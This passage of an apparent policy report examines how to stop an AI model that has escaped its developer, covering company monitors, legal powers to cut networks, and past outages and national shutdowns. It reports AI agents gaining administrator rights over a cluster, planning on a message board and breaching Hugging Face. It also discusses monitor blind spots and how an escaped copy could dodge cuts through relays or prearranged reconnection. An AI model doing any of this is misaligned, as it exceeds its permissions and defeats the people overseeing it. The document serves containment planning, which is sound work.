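OpenAI has since changed its procedures. An automated monitor reviews the models' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims for it to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a system that would end a test if nobody answered the page. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

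The rule about false alarms would probably have changed what happened on 27 June. The staff on call knew the activity was real but judged it harmless enough to continue. They would now have to pause it. If both half-hour targets were met, the pause would come within about an hour of the first sign.

OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since agents had been discussing their plans on the message board since 8 July. But OpenAI made this judgement after studying the attack, and it doesn't show how well the monitor would work against a model that concealed its reasoning.

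Anthropic has a classifier that monitors for attempts to get out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the first cut needs no human decision. Detection is the weak point. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its earlier sabotage monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Twenty of the attacks were missed in all ten runs, and only eight were caught every time.

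All these measures act on machines or accounts that a company controls, so they wouldn't stop an escaped copy. The same is true of Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks an agent's credentials. Axios also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid licence. Such chips could stop an escaped copy without a network cut if every country with advanced chips adopted them and nobody, including the model, bypassed the licence check.

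### Deciding whom to blame

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. They faced a much larger attack, a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and had to work out what it meant for the United States, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president.

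Participants favoured very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was responsible, because the agents in the scenario had already spread so widely. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis. The four runs show why the question of who is responsible could delay a decision even when everyone agrees that an attack is under way, though runs with volunteers can't predict what a real cabinet would do.

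A network responder needs to know what kind of model is responsible, because a phone call to the developer might be enough to stop a commercial model but not an open-weight one. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face considered both possibilities, a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Asking every large developer whether it recognises the activity would be an easy first step. OpenAI recognised its own agents within about a day of its last alert, once it compared evidence with Hugging Face.

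### Who can order a cut

A hosting company can usually suspend a customer's server under its own terms of service, and a network operator can block traffic that endangers its network. Neither needs approval from a court or a minister, so they can act fastest, but only on their own equipment, and they can also refuse to act. A court can order companies within its jurisdiction to act once somebody brings it evidence and a list of targets, as courts have often done against botnets. Responders would normally need a government to cut off many networks at once.

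In the United States the broadest power comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It originally let the president close radio stations, and Congress extended it to wires in January 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The president can close radio stations, which today would include mobile masts, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril" or another national emergency. Closing facilities for "wire communication", which plausibly covers the cables and equipment of internet providers, requires a state or threat of war involving the United States. The president must also judge the closure necessary for national security and defence.

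The power over wires requires a war or a threat of war, and an escaped model might not meet that condition. If a foreign government had released the model, a president could argue that there was a threat of war. If it had escaped from an American company by accident, that argument would be much weaker, and a provider could challenge the order in court. The government would therefore need to know who was responsible to judge whether an order was lawful, as well as whether it was wise. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does, and the government must compensate owners whose facilities it takes over. The law doesn't cover networks abroad or set out how to carry out a closure. No president is known to have used the power against the internet.

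American officials have narrower but better-rehearsed powers. Standard Operating Procedure 303, a federal protocol from 2006, covers shutting down mobile service, for instance to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone. State or federal homeland security officials request the shutdown, and a federal coordination centre asks a series of questions to confirm that the request is genuine and necessary before it notifies the carriers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can give emergency orders to civilian federal agencies, but not to private companies. On 31 January 2024 it ordered those agencies to disconnect vulnerable remote-access equipment made by Ivanti by the end of 2 February. They had about two days to disconnect known equipment, and they were obliged to comply.

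British ministers can act on a lower threshold, without a war or proclamation. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, the Secretary of State can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a provider's right to operate. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to protect public safety, public health or national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows wider measures through emergency regulations. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

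Newer AI laws mainly regulate developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a power due to apply from August 2026. These laws could help a government learn of an escape sooner, or make a developer switch off the copies it still controls, but they don't authorise anyone to disconnect a network. The Medicare breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law, which Information Age expects in 2027.

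### Acting on thin evidence

Whoever gives the order will have to decide how much evidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the escape is real, *H* the extra harm from waiting for confirmation, *e* the share of that harm the cut would prevent, and *C* the cost of the cut. Cutting now is then worthwhile if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

Suppose that, if a model has escaped, waiting would do a thousand times as much harm as the cut, and the cut would prevent half of that harm. Cutting is then justified if the probability of an escape is above one in 500. Nobody will have reliable values for these numbers during an emergency, but the formula shows why the same evidence can justify a small cut and not a large one. Pausing a test delays some research, while disconnecting a hosting company interrupts thousands of businesses, and cutting off a country can stop payments and emergency calls.

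The harm from waiting also depends on the doubling time. If copies double every two hours, spending six hours on confirmation means eight times as many copies. If they double every three days, the same six hours adds about 6 per cent, and disconnecting a country to avoid that delay would be foolish. Early on, responders probably won't know how fast the copies are doubling. They could start with cuts that are easy to reverse, such as isolating the suspected servers, while they measure the spread.

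Stopping the test on 27 June would have done OpenAI very little harm. A fair judgement of its decision not to stop would also need the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, because a team that gets many false alarms tends to take the next one less seriously. A rule that requires a pause removes some of the team's discretion. It suits tests because the company that makes the mistake also bears most of the loss.

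It would suit shared networks much less well. If signs of an escaped model automatically disconnected a country, anyone able to fake those signs could disconnect it. A government could reduce that risk by requiring confirmation from two independent sources before a large cut, and by making the order expire after a few hours unless someone renews it. It would have to settle both conditions in advance, along with who may give the order when the minister can't be reached.

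## Cutting off one network or hosting company

A developer that thinks a model is sending its weights out of a data centre can cut that building's outside links without asking anyone, and doing so mainly hurts the developer's customers. Staff have to cut every link, and large data centres have several, usually from different carriers, so that one broken cable can't take them offline. They can set the border routers to discard traffic, switch off the routers' outside ports or pull out the cables. Either of the first two takes about a minute for an engineer who is already logged in. Pulling cables takes longer, but a model that has gained control of the routers can't reverse it. A model could plausibly gain that control, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over one of the company's own clusters in July 2026.

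A delay of a few minutes in cutting the connection can decide whether the model gets out. In ten minutes, a link of one gigabit per second would carry 75 gigabytes of a one-terabyte file of weights, and a ten-gigabit link would carry 750. Three quarters of the weights are of little use without the rest, but a model that found another way out could resume the transfer where it had stopped. Companies rarely disconnect whole data centres on purpose, so the best evidence on how long this takes comes from accidents.

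### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021 Facebook disconnected all its data centres by mistake. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that, during routine maintenance on the backbone, the private network that links its data centres, engineers ran a command to check its available capacity. The command took down every connection in the backbone. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

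Facebook's smaller sites, which connect the backbone to the rest of the internet, also answer DNS queries. The company had set the DNS servers there to withdraw their own routes automatically if they lost contact with the data centres, because losing contact normally means that the site has a fault. This time every site lost contact at once, so they all withdrew their routes. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them to look up facebook.com.

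*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx, describes the Facebook outage as seen by the internet company Cloudflare. Facebook's route changes surged at about 15:40 UTC, and by about 15:50 its domain name had stopped working. It worked again at about 21:20, five and a half hours later. Some of Facebook's other addresses had routes throughout, so judging the outage by routes alone would have understated it.

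Engineers spent most of those hours getting access to the equipment. They normally managed the data centres over the network that had just failed, and their separate emergency connection was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools also depended on DNS. Facebook sent people to the buildings, but strict security slowed them down, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access.

The engineers then brought services back gradually, because power use had dropped by tens of megawatts in individual data centres and a sudden return of all the traffic could have damaged electrical equipment or caused new crashes. Facebook had practised this in drills that took whole regions offline, though never the entire backbone.

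### Rogers, July 2022

The Canadian operator Rogers took much longer to recover. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the country's telecoms regulator, traces the failure to a filter that staff deleted from a router at 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022. The filter had limited the routes that the router passed to the core, the central part of the network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. Without it, the core routers received the internet's full list of routes. They began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 all of them had run out of memory. More than 12 million customers lost service.

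Rogers had rated the whole upgrade as high risk. Its risk software lowered the rating for this step to "low" because the earlier steps had gone well, so nobody had to test the change in a laboratory first.

Staff needed about 14 hours to find the cause. At first they couldn't read the failed routers' error logs, and any of several changes they had made that night might have been responsible. They first examined the core routers, but the fault was in the routers that were flooding the core. At 6:00 the chief technology officer warned two competitors about possible cyberattacks. Rogers restored service in stages and limited how quickly phones could rejoin, because millions reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network again. The outage ended at about seven the next morning, 26 hours after the deletion.

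Rogers had a management network for reaching its equipment, but that network ran through the core. Rogers staff also used the company's own phone and home internet services. The first employees reached the operations centre after about two hours. Rogers told emergency call networks about the failure after almost four hours, and sent SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites after nearly five.

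Rogers' mobile masts kept transmitting while the core was down, so many phones stayed attached to Rogers. If the masts had stopped transmitting, those phones might have switched to a competitor's network for emergency calls. Anyone who deliberately disconnected a mobile operator's core would also need to switch off its masts, or they could keep phones from making emergency calls through another network.

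### What the accidents imply for a deliberate cut

Each company lost most of its connections within 15 minutes of a single command. A deliberate cut would probably take longer unless somebody had prepared it, because engineers would have to work out the right commands and get past safeguards. Facebook's checking tool, for example, was meant to block the kind of command that a responder might want to run.

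Another safeguard could undo the cut. Many routers can automatically reverse a change unless the engineer confirms it within a set time, which protects engineers who accidentally lock themselves out. Xona Partners note that Rogers had not set this up. If responders lost their own connection when they made the cut, they could not confirm the change, and a router with this feature turned on would put the data centre back online a few minutes later.

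A lockout stops responders from seeing which machines hold copies, collecting evidence or reconnecting a hospital they cut off by mistake, though it doesn't weaken the cut. Rogers has since built a separate management network and bought backup links from other companies. But a management link that still works after the cut could also give the model a way out, so it would be safer if the link reached only the routers and not the servers where the model runs.

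### Suspending a customer

After a copy has reached a rented server elsewhere, the hosting company can stop it more precisely. Most rented servers are virtual machines, which an employee can stop from a control panel in seconds. Blocking only the machine's traffic lets investigators try to record the running copy's memory, but it may alert the copy. If the company stops the machine instead, the stored copy normally survives, because suspended accounts keep their disks.

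The company also has to find everything the customer rents. A copy that has opened a second account under another name, or with another company, will survive. A copy that has taken over an innocent customer's server will also survive if the company treats the complaint as a billing or spam dispute and gives that customer a day to reply. The search is narrower for a large model because the processors it needs are scarce.

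### Null-routing and the CenturyLink failure

Carriers null-route single addresses (discard all traffic sent to them) every day, mostly to protect their own customers. When attackers flood a website with traffic, the site's network can request this by sending its carrier a tagged BGP announcement for that address. The carrier's routers then drop the traffic before it clogs the customer's link, but this also takes the site offline. Carriers normally accept these requests only from the network that holds the address, since otherwise anyone could knock a rival offline. A willing hosting company could get a copy's address blocked this way within minutes. If the company is unwilling, a responder has to persuade each carrier separately to block the address.

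An ordinary null route discards traffic to an address. Carriers can discard traffic from an address, or to one port, with Flowspec, an extension of BGP that distributes filtering rules, including mistaken ones, to all of a network's routers almost instantly. A customer had asked CenturyLink, one of the world's largest carriers, to block traffic from a single address. According to Medina and Kesavan's *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis*, the company's rule contained wildcards where it should have named the address. The rule began to block BGP itself just after 10:00 UTC on 30 August 2020.

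Routers exchange BGP messages over connections called sessions. When a CenturyLink router applied the rule, its sessions dropped. The rule had arrived through BGP, so it disappeared when the sessions dropped, and the router reconnected. The router then received its list of updates again, reached the same rule, and dropped its sessions again. Prince (2020), in *August 30th 2020*, also suggests this loop as a possible explanation for why the world's BGP traffic stayed at more than ten times its usual level for the whole outage.

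Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet* (2020) records that the number of address blocks announced by CenturyLink's main network fell from 13,478 at 9:56 to 1,691 at 10:11. CenturyLink ended the loop by blocking the faulty rule across its whole network. Service returned between about 14:30 and 15:30, depending on who measured it.

Many customers tried to get around the outage by withdrawing their routes from CenturyLink and using another carrier. This often failed because CenturyLink's overloaded routers didn't process the withdrawals and kept announcing the old routes to other networks. Those networks kept sending packets to CenturyLink, which dropped them. ThousandEyes, the monitoring firm that published Medina and Kesavan's analysis, withdrew its routes and even shut down its connection to CenturyLink, but CenturyLink still announced a path to it.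 Switching carriers worked better for GoToMeeting, a video-calling service that moved to GTT, because most networks happened to prefer GTT's route to the outdated one.

A route withdrawal therefore works only if the neighbouring network processes it. In this case the outdated routes led nowhere. But if a carrier's routers stopped updating and could still forward packets, a copy might stay reachable after its host had withdrawn the route. Neighbours can avoid the problem by disconnecting from the carrier. The Japanese carrier NTT had begun to do this by 13:00, and at about 14:00 CenturyLink asked Telia, another large carrier, to disconnect from it, probably to reduce the load on CenturyLink's routers.

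The failure is also evidence that losing a single carrier cuts off little, and it would barely have disrupted a copy of the model at a host with two carriers. Cloudflare's systems began moving traffic to other carriers within seconds, and by 10:11 they had finished in all 48 cities where it connected to CenturyLink. Its connection errors fell by half at once and soon to about a quarter of their peak. Most of the remaining errors came from hosts with no other carrier and from the outdated routes. Cloudflare measured a 3.5 per cent fall in worldwide traffic, nearly all of it because CenturyLink's own internet subscribers in the United States were offline.

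### Pakistan's block of YouTube

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan's attempt to block YouTube accidentally took the site offline in much of the world. The government had ordered internet providers to block it over a video it considered offensive. According to *The Day the YouTube Died* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008), Pakistan Telecom apparently set its own network to discard traffic to 256 of YouTube's addresses, which should have affected only Pakistan. But it also told its carrier, PCCW, that it had a route to those addresses, and PCCW passed this on without checking whether the addresses belonged to Pakistan Telecom.

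YouTube was announcing a larger block of 1,024 addresses that included the same 256. When two routes cover an address, routers use the one for the smaller block, so most routers that received the false announcement began sending YouTube's traffic to Pakistan Telecom, which discarded it. The first sign of the false route came at 18:47:45 UTC. By 18:49:30 it had reached 97 networks, and it spread no further. Brown estimates in CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* that a little over two thirds of the internet received it.

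At 20:07 YouTube announced the same 256 addresses itself, and about 40 networks dropped the false route within roughly a minute. Others kept it, because routers often choose the shorter of two routes to the same block, which for some led to Pakistan. At 20:18 YouTube split the block into two halves of 128 addresses, and 25 more networks switched back. But many networks ignore blocks that small. RIPE NCC, which allocates Europe's internet addresses, reports in *YouTube Hijacking* that the smaller announcement reached only 21 of the networks that supplied its routing data, compared with 105 for the block of 256. PCCW ended the episode at about 21:00 by withdrawing Pakistan Telecom's own routes, while still carrying those of other Pakistani networks.

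The false route spread in under two minutes. YouTube took 80 minutes to issue a correction, which then took effect about as quickly as the false route had spread.

A responder could deliberately repeat Pakistan Telecom's mistake by announcing the block of addresses that contains the model's address and discarding the traffic. The copy's host would not have to cooperate. But the announcement would usually have to cover at least 256 addresses to spread widely, and traffic from part of the internet would still reach the copy. The host could also counter the announcement as YouTube did. False announcements spread less far than in 2008, because many address holders now publish signed records of which network may announce their addresses, and most of the largest carriers reject announcements that contradict those records. A government could ask carriers to accept the false announcement, but it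 would be simpler to ask them to block the address.

| Accident | Time to disappear | Time to return | What stayed connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | About 10 minutes | 5.5 hours | Some addresses still had routes |
| Rogers, 2022 | 2 to 15 minutes | 26 hours | Masts, without working service |
| CenturyLink, 2020 | Under 15 minutes for most routes | 4.5 to 5.5 hours | Hosts with a second carrier |
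| YouTube, 2008 | Under 2 minutes | Up to a little over 2 hours | Nearly a third of the internet |

### Carriers that refuse to connect a host

When a hosting company ignores complaints, the carriers that connect it to the internet can drop it as a customer. The best-known case is McColo, whose customers used its servers in San Jose, California, to control several large botnets. *Another one bytes the dust*, by the anti-spam group Spamhaus, records that the group and others had warned about McColo for years. Those years passed before anyone presented convincing evidence to a company able to act on it. In November 2008 the Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to McColo's two carriers, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, and both cut it off on 11 November. Hurricane Electric told the newspaper that it had done so within an hour of looking into the evidence.

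McColo's servers gave instructions to hijacked computers around the world, which sent most of the spam. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, explains that disconnecting McColo separated the controllers of six major botnets from their machines, and confirms a sharp fall in spam at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spamhaus measured a drop of about 60 per cent. Other reports ranged from 5 to 90 per cent, partly because some organisations counted only the spam that got past their filters, and those filters had already been catching most of what these botnets sent.

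The controllers soon regained contact with some of their machines. McColo found a reseller that connected it to Telia's network on Saturday 15 November. Spamhaus thinks the connection lasted no more than a few hours, but Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control* repeats a report that it lasted about 12 hours, during which McColo sent up to 15 megabytes a second to servers in Russia. Researchers saw machines in the Rustock botnet receive the address of a new control server in Russia. Telia then cut McColo off again after complaints, according to *Dodgy ISP McColo briefly comes online, updates botnet* (Kirk, 2008).

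At 15 megabytes a second, almost 650 gigabytes could be sent in 12 hours. Both the speed and the duration are upper estimates, but that is nearly enough to transfer all of DeepSeek-V3. Ten copies of a 15-gigabyte model would take less than three hours. A gap that only prolonged a spam problem could therefore give a model time to copy itself to another host.

Srizbi, the largest of McColo's botnets, was able to reconnect without McColo. Computerwoche's *Estonian ISP cuts off control servers for Srizbi botnet* reports that it had infected at least 450,000 PCs and that its code included a fallback. Machines that lost their controllers looked for new control servers under a changing series of domain names. The security firm FireEye bought those names first for a while but then decided it could no longer afford them. The botnet's operators then registered names themselves and set up servers in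 Estonia. According to The Register (2008), around 100,000 infected machines could reach those servers for about 13 hours before the servers were disconnected, and one server in Frankfurt was still sending instructions afterwards.

Spam began to rise again two weeks after the cut. In December, an analyst quoted in eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* put it at about 40 per cent of its September level, twice the late-November figure. By the second half of March, it had returned to its level before the cut, according to Google data in Martin's *Spam levels recover* (2009).

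Srizbi itself shrank more than total spam did after its host was cut off. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) identified Srizbi's messages by an unusual pattern in how infected machines opened connections. At a company in Tokyo, Srizbi sent between 30 and 45 per cent of all spam in the spring and summer of 2008, but only between 2 and 8 per cent in the first three months of 2009. Other botnets had taken over much of its share, and total spam at the company was still only about half its peak. At a research network the researchers also monitored, total spam had almost recovered by April. Cutting off the host seems to have done lasting damage to Srizbi, the botnet that depended on it most, although Srizbi's customers found other suppliers.

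Disconnections of other hosts had similarly mixed results. Intercage, another American host, lost its connection in autumn 2008, shortly before McColo did, and Spamhaus reports that many of McColo's control servers had come from Intercage. In March 2010 two carriers disconnected Troyak, a network that connected control servers for the Zeus botnets, which stole banking details. The Register (2010) reported that about 100 of the 249 control servers on one watch list went offline. Thirty soon came back online, many of them because Troyak had found a new carrier in Moscow.

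In May 2025 the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, a hosting company that it accused of enabling Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. Sanctions make it illegal for European companies to do business with a host, which should force its carriers to drop it. Within weeks, though, Stark's business had reappeared under a new name, and much of its address space had moved to related companies. Dutch police had more success in November 2025, when they seized about 250 physical servers from a host that had come up in more than 80 investigations, taking thousands of virtual servers offline. Seizing servers also removes any copies of the model stored on them, which a carrier can't do, but it works only where police have jurisdiction and know where the servers are.

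### Known addresses and unknown hosts

If responders know a copy's address and its host is willing to help, the host can probably disconnect it within minutes once responders reach the right employee. Reaching that employee is likely to take longer. YouTube took 80 minutes to respond to a failure on a Sunday evening, even though all its users could see it. If copies double every two hours, their number would grow by about 60 per cent in that time, so having an emergency phone number for the host may matter more than what routing equipment the host has.

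Responders who know of several copies should try to disconnect them all at once, because disconnecting one may warn the others. A model could prepare for this as Srizbi's programmers did, by choosing in advance where its copies should reconnect if they lose contact. But if copies are doubling fast, it would usually be better to disconnect the known ones immediately than to wait until every copy is found.

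If a host refuses to cut off the copy, responders have to ask the host's carriers to disconnect it. Given good evidence, carriers may act within an hour, as Hurricane Electric did, but a single new carrier is enough to put the host back online, and McColo found one in four days. Responders could reduce that risk by warning the other large carriers before the cut and watching BGP for the host's addresses, since a new connection shows up there within minutes. They would also have to watch for the same customers reappearing at other addresses. Stark's reorganisation suggests that a determined host can arrange such a move in weeks, and a copy with a working connection could move itself in hours. The cut would then only have delayed the copy, which helps only if police use the time to reach the servers.

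None of these methods works well against a copy whose host is unknown. A copy can send its traffic through hijacked home computers or a commercial relay service, so that its victims see only the relay's address. If that address is blocked, the copy can switch to another relay. Investigators can trace the traffic back if the relay's provider keeps connection records, but each relay may lead to another in a different country, and each provider may require its own legal order. Many carriers keep samples of their traffic, and a large file is more likely to show up in them than a short command. A copy is therefore much harder to trace once it has finished sending its weights and only exchanges short messages.

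## Cutting off a country

When responders know which country a copy is in but not which host it uses, the government there can disconnect the whole country from the rest of the internet. It can compel companies that would ignore a complaint from abroad. Governments have cut their countries off many times, usually during protests or wars, and outside researchers have tracked several of these shutdowns minute by minute.

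The measurements start when connections begin to disappear. The government may have ordered the shutdown hours or days earlier, so counting from the order, a shutdown takes at least as long as the times below.

### Methods and how outsiders detect them

The bluntest method is for a government to order internet providers to withdraw their routes, which leaves foreign networks with no path into the country. A government can also order mobile operators to turn off data, as Iran did at night for about two weeks in 2022, for around 100 hours in total. Iran left fixed lines working, which limited the economic damage, according to *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) by IODA, a Georgia Tech project that monitors internet outages.

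If most foreign traffic passes through a few national gateways, the government can discard it there without removing the routes. It can also slow the traffic until most services stop working, or discard everything except connections to approved sites or from approved users. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) describes how Iran heavily slowed traffic, blocked protocols and inspected packets at a central border gateway in June 2025.

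A government that wants to exempt some users from a shutdown can't withdraw all its internet routes. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) points out that Iran could not have given selected people and organisations access if it had done so.

| Method | Do routes stay visible? | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | No | Address blocks disappear from BGP |
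| Turning off mobile data | Depends on the operator | Mobile networks go quiet |
| Filtering at the gateway | Yes | Probes get no answer and traffic stops |
| Slowing traffic | Yes | Traffic falls, though probes may still get answers |
| Allowing only approved sites or users | Yes | A small amount of traffic continues |

IODA uses three signals to distinguish these. It compares BGP routes every five minutes, and it pings devices in about 4.2 million blocks of 256 addresses at least every ten minutes. The third signal comes from a "telescope", a large range of unused addresses that receives stray packets, many from infected machines. If packets from a country stop arriving there, the country has probably lost its connection, even if its routes look normal. Cloudflare and the monitoring firm Kentik measure traffic itself, and NetBlocks, another monitoring group, scans a country's addresses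 to see which respond.

Any one of these signals can mislead. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) compared several of them during Iran's two shutdowns of 2026. More than 80 per cent of Iran's address blocks kept their routes while almost no traffic got through, so a responder who relied on routes would have thought the country was still online. After each shutdown, the number of Iranian machines that seemed to answer scans rose to about 3.6 times its normal level, but most of the answers were fake. A device at Iran's gateway was sending them for whole blocks of addresses, including addresses that no machine can have. A responder who relied on scans would have greatly overestimated the recovery.

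### Egypt, January 2011

Egypt cut itself off from the internet on the night of 27 January 2011, two days after mass protests began. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013) reconstructed the night from public BGP records in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*. At 20:00 UTC the internet had routes to 2,928 Egyptian address blocks. Fifteen of them disappeared at 20:24, and the losses reached 236 over the next two hours. The main cut began at 22:12:26 and removed about 2,500 blocks within 20 minutes. By 23:30 only 176 (6 per cent) were left.

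The monitoring firm Renesys found that Telecom Egypt's routes disappeared first, followed in quick succession by those of Raya, Link Egypt, Etisalat Misr and Internet Egypt, as reported in Converge Digest's *Renesys* (2011). Dainotti and colleagues warn that this order doesn't show when each provider received instructions. Estimates of the share of routes withdrawn vary with which address blocks an analyst counts as Egyptian. CircleID (2011) published a figure of 88 per cent.

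RIPE NCC's *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January* lists 51 networks that announced Egyptian addresses, but the government didn't have to deal with all of them because four main providers carried almost all the country's foreign traffic. Lincoln Daily News (2011) reported at the time that they carried all of it. Most undersea cables led to one building, the Ramses Exchange, which belonged to the state telecoms company. The government left the cables alone. Cowie (2011) noted that night, in *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, that traffic between Europe and Asia was still passing through Egypt.

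The main exception was Noor, a provider that served the stock exchange and several banks. All 83 of its address blocks stayed online for four days, then disappeared almost at once at 20:46 UTC on 31 January. Some of the state provider's blocks remained reachable through foreign carriers, and at least three answered pings from Italy on 1 February. Egypt's few routes for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses that hardly anyone there used, also stayed up. Dainotti and colleagues think the operators probably overlooked them.

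Egypt's government ended the shutdown on 2 February, after almost five and a half days. The first routes returned at 09:29:31 UTC, and by 09:56 more than 2,500 address blocks were back.

During Egypt's shutdown, some networks could still send packets out but could not receive any. Computers infected with Conficker, a worm that spreads by attacking random addresses, kept sending attacks abroad, while those in a botnet that depended on outside commands seem to have lost contact. The botnet began a large scan of the internet on 31 January without them, and they joined in soon after the routes returned.

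A model on a network cut off as Egypt's was could in principle send its weights out without receiving any replies, by adding enough duplicate data to make up for lost packets. It would need a computer abroad already waiting for the file. A filter that also discarded outgoing packets would prevent this, so a government trying to contain a model would do better to use both methods.

### Iran, November 2019

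Iran took much longer in November 2019, when protests broke out over fuel prices. NetBlocks (2019) recorded the first outages in the city of Mashhad on the evening of Friday 15 November. The large mobile operators lost their connections at about 14:00 UTC on Saturday. Fixed-line providers followed one after another, and at 18:45 only 7 per cent of normal connectivity remained.

*Iran's nation-wide Internet blackout* (2019), by OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, shows that the operators also used different methods. The three mobile operators withdrew routes, while one state network kept every route but stopped carrying traffic. Iran Telecom's routes fell in three steps between 16:30 and 20:00. OONI concluded that each operator had probably carried out the order itself, because a single switch would have cut them all off at the same time.

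Cutting the last few per cent of connectivity took days. Connectivity was at 5 per cent after 24 hours and at 4 per cent after 65, when some of the last networks were still going offline. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the share of Iran's address blocks with a route fell most on 20 and 21 November, from 85 per cent before the shutdown to 55 per cent. By then the government was close to ending the shutdown. Connectivity began to recover after 113 hours and had reached 64 per cent by hour 163, according to NetBlocks.

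Part of the delay was deliberate, because Iran didn't want to cut off everyone. *Iran cuts 95% of Internet traffic* (Donelan, 2019) reports that home and mobile users were almost completely blocked while many financial and business networks worked normally. Some hosting companies also kept their connections. OONI's testers found that a server rented inside Iran could still reach both Iranian users and the outside world. A rented server is a likely place for a copy of a model, so this shutdown might have missed the copy while disconnecting millions of phones.

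### Iran, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Iran could stop traffic at the border without asking each provider to act. The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries most of the country's foreign traffic. A smaller gateway, IPM, began as the universities' connection. Filterwatch (2025) reports that during the war with Israel in June 2025, the government tightened restrictions over several days until international traffic had fallen by about 90 per cent. Many domestic services kept working.

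The next shutdown, on 8 January 2026, was faster and far more complete. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) describes it using Kentik's traffic data. TIC began withdrawing its IPv6 routes at 11:42 UTC, which had little effect on ordinary users but gave almost five hours' warning. Traffic started to collapse at 16:30 and had practically stopped by 18:45, although about 98 per cent of routes for the older IPv4 protocol stayed in place. *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) reports that nearly 90 per cent of the traffic seen by Cloudflare disappeared in the first half hour, and that the next day traffic was below 0.01 per cent of its earlier peaks.

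Even with two gateways, the shutdown was incomplete. Several universities came back online through IPM for a few hours on 9 January. The shutdown also disabled things the government probably wanted to keep, such as the domestic network and approved users' SIM cards. IODA cites Project Ainita, an Iranian internet-freedom group, as reporting that the shutdown looked rushed. Filterwatch takes the early IPv6 withdrawals as a sign of planning. Both may be right, since a government can prepare a shutdown and still carry it out badly.

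Iran shut down its connections again on 28 February, after American and Israeli air strikes. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic begin to drop sharply at about 07:00 UTC and fall to well under 1 per cent of its earlier level. Service began to return on 26 May, 87 days later. The reopening, like the shutdown, looked centralised. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka were probing thousands of Iranian addresses from five cities worldwide, and the same group of about 430 began to respond to probes from all five within 18 hours.

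### Afghanistan, September 2025

Afghanistan has no national filtering system, but the Taliban can order telecoms companies to disconnect the country, as Doug Madory of Kentik told DW. They did so on 29 September 2025. *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (Belson, 2025) reports that traffic fell to almost nothing just after 12:30 UTC, though Kabul's fell about half an hour later than other regions'. The number of announced blocks of 256 IP addresses dropped from 604 to 197 in the first 20 minutes, and most of the remaining blocks were withdrawn over the next 90 minutes.

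Eight blocks were still online at the end of the day. Five appeared to be routed through Pakistan Telecom, and the other three through an American company, Psychz Networks. All eight belonged to mobile or wireless providers.

From mid-September, the Taliban had practised by cutting fibre connections in as many as 15 provinces. In some places they later reconnected government offices and banks over private point-to-point links. Providers also knew about the national cut in advance and warned their customers, according to Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Plunged Into Blackout After Nationwide Telecom, Internet Shutdown* (2025). Service returned after about two days. The Internet Society (2025) gives nine and a half days, which presumably includes some of the provincial cuts.

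| Shutdown | Time to cut | Lowest level reached | Known remaining paths | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | 20 minutes for most routes, 4 days for Noor | 6% of routes on the first night | Noor, some state-provider blocks, IPv6 | 5.5 days |
| Iran, November 2019 | About 5 hours, after a day of local outages | 4% of connectivity | Banks, businesses, rented servers, DNS | About a week |
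| Iran, June 2025 | Several days, in stages | About 10% of traffic | Approved users, circumvention tools | 4 to 7 days |
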